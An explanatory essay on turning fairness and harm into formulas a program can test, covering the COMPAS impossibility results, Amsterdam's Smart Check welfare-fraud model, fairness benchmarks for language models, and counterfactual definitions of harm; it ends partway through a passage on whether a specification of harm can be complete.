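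Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and counted how many COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe started with the flagged people and counted how many reoffended. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's number, and a judge reading a score about Northpointe's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) described the disagreement in the *Washington Post* as an ethical one about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

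The exact percentages may be unreliable. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important problem in how ProPublica put together its two-year data. Arrests are also only a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate how often they reoffend, and a formula that treats arrests as an accurate record of crime cannot correct for that.

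### Seven definitions a program could test

Let $A$ be a person's group and $S$ their score. Let $\hat Y$ be 1 if the program flags them, and $Y$ be 1 if they reoffend. The main definitions of fairness become conditions on these quantities.

| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Calibration | $P(Y=1\mid S=s,A)$ is the same for both groups at every score $s$ |
| Equal positive predictive value | $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A)$ is the same for both groups |
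| Equal false positive rates | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A)$ is the same for both groups |
| Equal false negative rates | $P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A)$ is the same for both groups |
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A)$ is the same for both groups |
| Individual fairness | $D(C(x_1),C(x_2))\le L\,d(x_1,x_2)$ for every two people |
| Counterfactual fairness | $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=\hat Y_{A\leftarrow b}$ for every person |

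Testing any of the first five takes a few lines of code and a table of past cases. For false positive rates, the code could be:

```python
def false_positive_rate(group):
    innocent = [p for p in group if not p.reoffended]
    return sum(p.flagged for p in innocent) / len(innocent)

fair = abs(false_positive_rate(a) - false_positive_rate(b)) <= 0.02
```

The formula includes a tolerance of 0.02 because two rates measured on real people are almost never identical. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) notes that there is little agreement on how large this tolerance should be. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use for hiring, is demographic parity with a generous tolerance. It treats a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of another's as a warning sign.

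Individual fairness requires a program to treat similar people similarly. Written as a formula, it requires $D(C(x), C(y)) \le L \, d(x, y)$ for every two people $x$ and $y$, where $C(x)$ is the decision about person $x$, $D$ measures how different two decisions are, $d$ measures how different two people are, and $L$ is a constant. A program can test this only after somebody has written $d$, which means deciding, for example, whether someone who stole at 18 is similar to someone who stole at 40.

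A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to the other group. To check this, the program needs a causal model of what else about the person would have been different. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of caste and education. If the model treats education as partly a result of caste, changing a person's caste also changes their schooling, and a lender that relies on schooling may fail the test. The same lender passes if the model treats education as independent of caste, because the schooling then stays fixed. The formula doesn't specify which of these models to use, so whoever draws the causal model has to choose. Definitions of harm have a similar gap, since they don't specify the default against which to compare what happened.

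### Why the definitions conflict

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people each, half of group A and a quarter of group B reoffend. In each group, the program misses 40 percent of reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 200 | 100 |
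| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 300 | 650 |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in A who do not reoffend (40 percent), and only 100 of the 750 in B (13.3 percent).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this. If $p$ is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

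$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

With PPV at 0.6 and FNR at 0.4, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor depends on $p$, which no change to the program's code can alter. It is 1 in group A and one third in group B, so the false positive rate has to be three times as high in A.

The program can still equalise the false positive rates if it gives up equality on another measure. Suppose it cancels two thirds of the flags in group A at random. About 100 correct flags and 67 wrong ones remain, so 60 percent of flagged people still reoffend and the false positive rate falls to 13.3 percent, the same as in B. But the program now misses 80 percent of reoffenders in A and 40 percent in B. Alternatively, it could wrongly flag 300 people in B instead of 100. Both error rates would then match across the groups, but only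 a third of flagged people in B would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in A.

Some critics of ProPublica thought a cutoff of 4 was too low for calling someone high-risk. Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates remained at a cutoff of 7, and the identity shows that it must persist at any cutoff where a flag means the same for both groups. ProPublica accepted the mathematics, and its article *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported that the disparity followed from the design of the test.

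Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, a share $s$ of the people with score $s$ reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

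All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. To see why, let $y$ be the average score of reoffenders and $x$ the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to $p$, so

$$p=(1-p)\,x+p\,y,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

If $y$ is 0.6 in both groups of the example, $x$ is 0.4 in A and 0.13 in B. When $p$ differs between the groups, the same $x$ and $y$ can fit both only if $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 0, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. When $p$ is the same in both groups, giving everybody the score $p$ satisfies all three conditions, though a court would learn nothing from it about any particular defendant.

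Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem covers any method of producing scores, so a panel of judges estimating probabilities would face the same conflict. But the conflict can be small. If 49 percent of group B reoffended instead of 25 percent, B's false positive rate in the example would be 38.4 percent, compared with 40 percent for A, a difference few people would object to.

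### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

These results were already well known when Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city tried to build a model that would fairly pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model itself.

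Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. Leaving them out did not make the results equal. These are the first model's figures, measured in four ways:

| Share of applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
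| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of the four measures. The exception was that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones in this data were worth investigating. Because these base rates differed, the definitions of fairness were bound to conflict.

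The city decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. This measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent applicants who are flagged. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7 percent on its chosen measure, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for an innocent Dutch applicant.

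To reduce the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. Before this reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag a non-Western applicant as a Western one. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged both groups at nearly equal rates. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a public entry written for the pilot, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

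However, reweighting widened the gap in how often a flag was mistaken and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The theorems rule out satisfying every definition of fairness at once, but a model can often improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the mathematics when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. In the example of 1,000 people, cancelling flags at random in group A closed the gap in false positive rates and narrowed the gap in how many people the program flagged, without changing how likely a flagged person was to reoffend, but the program missed a larger share of reoffenders.

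In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The extra flags probably came from a cutoff that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The reversal is harder to explain. Chance could account for some of it, because dividing 1,600 applications by nationality and sex leaves smaller groups, and equal shares on old cases do not guarantee equal shares on new ones.

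The project's manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. Applications went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, according to the city's own analysis. One of the data scientists pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision to accept a biased process.

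### Who chooses, and for which decision

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that no evidence could have shown Amsterdam which definition was right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone finds apple pie neither tastier nor less tasty than lemon sorbet. If the two were equal, adding cream to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet, but often it doesn't. Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Goodman believes definitions of fairness are on a par too. A reward function cannot represent parity because it gives numbers, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People must therefore commit to a definition themselves, after which a program can apply it.

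The diner may merely be unsure which dessert is better. Chang replies that people have authority over their own tastes, but that argument is less convincing for a public policy. The practical advice holds either way, since somebody has to choose and a program cannot do it for them. Amsterdam documented its choice well, but the elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. Council member Elisabeth IJmker thought that questions such as what bias is belonged to politics and could not go "into a checkbox".

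Other critics thought the formulas didn't address the main problem. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, argued that the system was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. None of the group comparisons measures whether a system is proportionate. A model that wrongly investigated 90 percent of innocent people in every group would have equal false positive rates. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues for dealing with the causes of discrimination instead of adding some optimisation afterwards.

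Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, objected that fairness between two groups can hide unfairness within them. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 percent of Dutch men, 20 percent of Dutch women, 20 percent of non-Dutch men and 10 percent of non-Dutch women, and the four groups are the same size. The rate is 15 percent for each nationality and 15 percent for each sex, so the model passes both tests. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and a pilot of 1,600 people would have fewer than two people per combination on average.

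These objections show that a system can pass a fairness test and still be unfair. But the tests were useful because they revealed bias in the first model and in the caseworkers, whose decisions nobody had systematically tried to correct.

Some of the conflict between definitions disappears once people state what a flag will be used for. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. If the sentence is a year longer, ProPublica's rates imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended serve 5.4 extra months on average, and white ones 2.8, so false positives are the obvious concern. But the US federal courts have a risk score, the PCRA, that is meant to direct help to people at high risk. If COMPAS were used that way, a false positive would mean support for someone who needed it less, and the more serious complaint would be that 48 percent of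 white reoffenders and 28 percent of black ones went without help.

This tells people which error to worry about most, but the other definitions still matter. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things for different groups, whoever uses it has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group. A court that cared only about false positives could end up with judges who privately adjust the scores by race.

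### Fairness tests for language models

A general-purpose language model may screen a job application, edit an email and answer a medical question within a few minutes, so there is no single decision for a fairness formula to describe. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of the usual definitions carries over to such a model as a whole. Developers cannot just leave out people's group membership, because it appears throughout ordinary text. If a story explains that Alice found South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her origin removes the explanation. Comparing rates between groups requires a clear population, which text from the internet lacks. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity for every possible use, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for each. Information that a lender should ignore,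 such as sex, may be essential to a doctor.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove this mathematically and that someone may find definitions better suited to these models. Their argument is a reason not to declare a model fair in general. It is a much weaker objection to testing one model on one job, such as ranking a fixed set of applicants, where there is a population and a decision to count. They recommend such tests themselves.

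Other researchers have adapted the formulas. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* notes that group definitions compare numbers, so they don't suit long written answers. It proposes a measure of similarity between texts, and compares groups of answers instead of single pairs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) applies demographic parity to reward models, the learned models that score answers during training, by requiring the average reward to be about equal across social groups. Like demographic parity elsewhere, this ignores whether the groups really differ. If a language model wrote worse answers for one group, a reward model that scored them accurately would fail the test.

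Treating everyone identically can be a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. In one, a clothing shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and the model must say which headwear the shop might forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because American law requires reasonable accommodation of religious practice.

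Wang and colleagues measured how often a model drew a distinction when it should, and how often the distinctions it drew were appropriate. Two models from 2024 that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older tests rarely reached 0.75 on either measure. Instructions to be unbiased usually made models worse at recognising real differences. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences had the opposite effect, and models then drew distinctions where they shouldn't. Half of the new benchmarks depend on contestable values, such as support for affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues advise users to pick the ones that match their own values.

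Work from 2026 has returned to causal models. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that existing methods need reworking because a language model in effect builds its own account of how every variable affects the others. Plečko's method separates a disparity into the causal routes that produce it, and estimates how much comes from differences between the model's account and the real world. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, remove causal effects from what a model writes. The user supplies a causal diagram and selects which effects to remove. The user can keep routes they consider justifiable, so two employers who disagree about whether education justifies a pay gap can get different salaries from the same method.

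## Harm written as a formula

To test for harm, a program has to compare a person's welfare with a baseline. Formal definitions of harm differ mainly in how they set that baseline, and in difficult cases this choice usually determines whether something counts as harm.

### Asimov's First Law in a planning program

In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots a First Law: a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of this law into something a program could check. In one of their examples, a user asks a software assistant to get a disk below 90 percent full, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

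They proposed two kinds of instruction. The first, `dont-disturb`, forbids the program to make a given statement false at any point. For the disk, the user could write:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file) )
```

This means every file `f` must either still exist or be on a backup tape. Before the program adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against every `dont-disturb` statement. Deleting `paper.tex` would violate this one unless the file is on tape, so the program must back the file up first or leave it alone. The second instruction, `restore`, requires only that a statement be true again at the end. For example, a program that unpacks compressed files to search them must compress them again afterwards. A `dont-disturb` statement overrides the user's orders, and the orders override `restore`.

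The program can do these checks quickly, but it detects only the harms covered by the statements somebody wrote. If the statement above were the only one, the program could email the files to a stranger.

The rule also forbids only new damage, because it compares the result with the world as the program found it. If everyone can already read a private file when the program starts, the program doesn't have to fix that. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the program knows everything relevant and that nothing changes unless the program changes it, so how things were before is the same as how they would have been without the program. In the real world, the two can differ. A doctor who slows a fatal disease may leave the patient worse off than before, but better off than without treatment.

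Weld and Etzioni did not solve the second half of the law, about inaction. They considered applying the same constraints to other people's actions, but the program has no information about other people's goals, so it might tidy up while someone is still working. It might also reject useful tasks and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

### Comparing with what would have happened

According to the best-known philosophical definition, the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if they would have been better off had it not happened. More exactly, the person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur (Hanna, 2015, *Harm*).

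This account gives counterintuitive results in two kinds of case. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and by this account the heart attack did not harm him. In the other case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Batman has harmed him, although most people would call this failing to do him a favour.

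Both examples come from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who concluded that moral theory should do without the concept of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes him calling it a "Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved notions should replace. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, the main rival account, which defines harming people as causing them to be in a bad state, also faces counterexamples that seem fatal.

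Hanna defends the comparative account. In Bradley's version of the golf story, the Joker persuades Batman to keep the clubs. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin by stopping him from getting them, and that Batman's change of mind harms Robin too, though only a little, because it has the same effect on him. Hanna suspects that people resist this because they are more inclined to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. Anyone who still disagrees could require that an event make a person worse off by some minimum amount before it counts as harmful. A programmer would have to choose that amount. A reply, also titled *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that Bradley's two problems have the same cause.

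### Expected harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. They compare the action $a$ with a chosen *default* action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. If $U(y)$ is how well off a person is with outcome $y$, then the harm done by $a$ is, in slightly simplified form,

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}.$$

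Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default would have produced, and its probability takes into account what actually happened. Because of the maximum, only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. A matching formula for benefit counts the cases where the default would have been worse.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

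| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

Treatment 1 has no effect in 40 percent of patients, and the disease kills half of them. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have survived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Each treatment raises the survival rate by 0.3, which equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Richens and colleagues proved that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected welfare over the default. A system that maximises survival therefore ranks the two treatments equally, while doctors prefer the first.

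To make a system avoid harm, they subtract a multiple of it from welfare:

$$V=U-\lambda h.$$

Treatment 1 scores higher here with any positive $\lambda$, but the size of $\lambda$ matters a lot in other cases. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cured 99 percent of patients and killed 1 percent, so its expected harm was 0.005. With $\lambda=100$, it would score 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, while treatment 1 would score 0.8 and no treatment would score 0.5. The system would therefore rank treatment 2 below no treatment, even though half of untreated patients die of the disease. With this $\lambda$, a treatment must benefit at least 101 people for each one it harms to score as well as no treatment, and treatment 2 benefits only 99. Setting $\lambda$ means choosing that ratio, much as setting a crash penalty means choosing an acceptable crash rate.

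Richens and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 100 on a real drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a statistical model, learned from randomised trials, of how much each dose reduces symptoms, and took a dose of zero as the default. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day when they ignored harm and 17.3 with $\lambda=100$. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower one could halve the expected harm with 0.2 percent less effect, or cut it by 90 percent with 2 percent less effect. The model measured welfare only by symptoms, so "harm" meant having worse symptoms than without the drug, and no other side effect counted.

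Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice makes an investment that will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. If the assistant also loses points for variance, it either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty. It never makes the $10 trade, because it would still lose points for the investment's original variance. An assistant that loses points for expected harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

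### What an ordinary reward function cannot measure

An ordinary reward function scores the action taken and the result. Richens and colleagues call such an objective *factual* because it does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. They proved that, under mild conditions, for every factual objective some change in the environment makes it favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another one offers at least as much expected welfare with less expected harm.

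In the medical example, a designer could subtract extra points whenever a patient dies after treatment 2. That would work until the drugs' effects changed. If the two drugs swapped effects, the same penalty would push the system towards the one that now kills people. Both would still save 80 percent of patients, so retraining on survival figures would not reveal the swap. The theorem shows that such a change is always possible, but not that it is likely.

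The harm formula avoids the problem by using information that trials cannot provide, since no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. If 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with treatment, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if everyone who would have survived untreated also survives with treatment, and 0.2 if everyone who dies with treatment would have survived without it. The exact figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how each treatment works. Richens and colleagues assume that the system has this description, in the form of a causal model, and the system's measure of harm can only be as accurate as that model.

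Checking a system from outside has a similar limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) showed in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that someone who sees only an AI system's decisions and their results can put bounds on the harm the system expects to cause, but generally cannot work out the exact amount.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Their causal model lists the available actions and possible outcomes, with equations that determine which outcome follows. Each outcome $o$ has a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, and the default utility is $d$. If someone does $x$ and the outcome is $o$, then $x$ harms a person when two conditions hold:

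- H1: $u(o)<d$, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: there is an alternative action $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$, such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The harm is *strict* if a third condition also holds:

- H3: $u(o)\le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would in fact have led to.

The outcomes $o'$ and $o''$ can differ because of how Beckers and colleagues define causing, which also takes three conditions:

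- AC1: $x$ and $o$ both happened.
- AC2: if some of the other variables keep the values they actually had, changing $x$ to $x'$ produces $o'$.
- AC3: the cause includes nothing irrelevant.

The second condition solves the heart attack case. One variable in the model records whether the cannonball killed Batman. It did not, because he was already dead. If we keep that variable at its actual value and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

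The verdict in the golf clubs example depends on H1. Batman's keeping the clubs causes Robin to go without them, so H2 holds. If the default is having no clubs, Robin is not below it and Batman has not harmed him. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his caddy, clubs at the start of every season, receiving clubs is a reasonable default, and keeping them harms Robin. Beckers and colleagues treat tipping in the same way. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be identical in both countries, so the verdict changes only because the default does.

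In their third case, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a motorway. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to react, so the car does not alert Bob, its driver, but steers into the safety fence, injuring him. The utilities are 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

Suppose the model has only two actions, steering into the fence and doing nothing. The car never hit the stationary car, so AC2 allows holding that fact fixed while changing the action to "do nothing". Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. The default is being unhurt, so steering into the fence also harmed him. But doing nothing would in fact have led to the worse crash, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car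 had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third action, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

| Case | Default | Alternatives in the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf clubs | No clubs | Give the clubs | No harm |
| Golf clubs | New clubs each season | Give the clubs | Strict harm |
| Car | Bob unhurt | Do nothing | Harm, but not strict |
| Car | Bob unhurt | Do nothing, or alert Bob | Strict harm |
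| Car | An injury like the one from the fence | Do nothing, or alert Bob | No harm |

### Choosing one default for the code

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They call it a feature of their definition that people can disagree about the default, because the definition makes clear exactly what they disagree about. That would help a court, since Bob and the manufacturer can accept the same equations and argue only about whether "alert Bob" belongs in the list of actions. But a program that has to act needs a value of $d$ and a list of actions before anything happens.

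A single value of $d$ for everyone works badly. If $d$ is 0.5, a program that lowers someone's welfare from 0.9 to 0.6 has not harmed them, because they are still above the default. If $d$ is 1, a charity's program that raises a family from 0.2 to 0.4 has harmed them if a larger parcel would have raised them to 0.5. The default therefore has to vary with the situation, as Beckers and colleagues intend, and someone must write a function that returns the right default for each person and situation. For tips, looking up the country might be enough. For the golf clubs, the function would have to depend on whether what Batman did in earlier seasons gave Robin a reasonable expectation. Writing such a function for everyday life would mean writing down what people may reasonably expect from each other.

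Whoever lists the possible actions also has some control over the verdict. A manufacturer that leaves out "alert the driver" makes its car look better. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. The rescue did no harm if the only alternative is letting Betty drown, but it did harm her if the model includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact and the default is an unbroken arm.

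The default action in Richens and colleagues' formula raises another form of the same difficulty, because by their measure it never causes harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The formula puts the harm at zero if following the guidelines is the default. If the default is doing nothing, a robot that watches someone drown has also done no harm, so the formula leaves out the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction.

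Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful. They also argue that it is too slow to compute except in small models, so it could not be used on the drug-dose problem. Beckers and colleagues agree that the definition is hard to compute in general, but expect that people will need only small models for questions of harm.

A programmer who has to use one of these definitions could run it with several plausible defaults and refer the case to a person when the results differ. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' proposal to check an action against several readings of a safety rule. These referrals would probably interrupt people a lot.

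### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem that appears when there are more than two options. They define a treatment's harm as the share of patients who do worse on it than they would have done on the existing treatment. Their invented example has six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from worst to best:

1. death within a year
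2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis, as before
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

With no treatment, one sixth of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get outcome 4. With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5. With weak antibiotics, five sixths get outcome 3 and one sixth get outcome 6.

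Trials don't show how the same patient would do on two treatments, but they do limit the possibilities. Strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with no treatment and benefit the rest, so a doctor who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm will choose them. Weak antibiotics also harm between a third and a half of patients compared with strong ones, so the doctor switches again. But weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients compared with no treatment, so two switches that each met the doctor's rule leave most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

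The circle arises because the rule counts how many people are harmed but ignores how badly. Going from latent tuberculosis to a resistant form counts the same as going from a cure to a resistant form. Richens and colleagues' formula measures the size of each harm. With one fixed default, it also gives every treatment a single score, so its ranking of treatments cannot form a circle.

Their formula has another problem if the default is whatever treatment a hospital already uses. Suppose the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points. All three treatments then average 3.5 points, and switching between any two of them harms some patients. With any positive $\lambda$, the default scores 3.5 and both alternatives score less. Three hospitals that start with different treatments would each be advised to keep the one they have.

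Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing treatment. This always produces a consistent ranking, and ordinary trials supply all the probabilities it needs. The ranking then depends on the numbers that someone assigns to the outcomes:

| Points for outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
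| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order, but the last two sets rank the treatments in opposite orders. The proposal also loses the distinction Richens and colleagues wanted to make between their two treatments. Both save 80 percent of patients, so by this definition neither is more harmful than the other.

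### Harm rates in reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to use these measures in training. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$R(a)=Y(a)-\beta\cdot \mathrm{HR}(x;a,a').$$

$Y(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, and HR is the *harm rate*, the share of people in state $x$ who would do worse under $a$ than under a reference action $a'$. The designer chooses $\beta$ and the reference action $a'$. In the introductory example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, with an average harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 points and a harm rate of one quarter.

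Here too, no data show how one patient would have done under both actions. The researchers fill the gap with an assumed correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. In the version based on normal distributions,

$$\mathrm{HR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'},$$

where $r$ is an action's average outcome, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Suppose a new drug averages 6 points and the reference drug 5, each with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36 percent if $\rho$ is 0, 13 percent if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. The researchers recommend trying a range of values.

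They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four groups of drug combinations.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 0.38 |
| Trained without a penalty | 6.06 | 0.27 |
| Trained with β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.32 | 0.12 |
| Trained with β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.10 | 0.07 |

The larger penalty cut the harm rate by about three quarters and the outcome by 16 percent. Results with $\rho$ at 0.5 and 1 were similar. However, the policy trained without a penalty has the same reported harm rate for all three values of $\rho$, although by the formula it should change. The researchers presumably measured harm with one fixed correlation throughout. If so, the similar results don't show how much the harm estimates depend on the assumed correlation.

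The harm rate counts a slight disadvantage and a disaster equally, which causes Sawant and Stensrud's circle. Using one fixed reference action avoids the circle but doesn't fix this flaw. The paper also defines a "harm value" that measures the size of the loss, but its main results use the rate.

### Whether a specification of harm can be complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and $I$ the information in a specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information $I(O;I)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

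$$I(O;I)<H(O),$$

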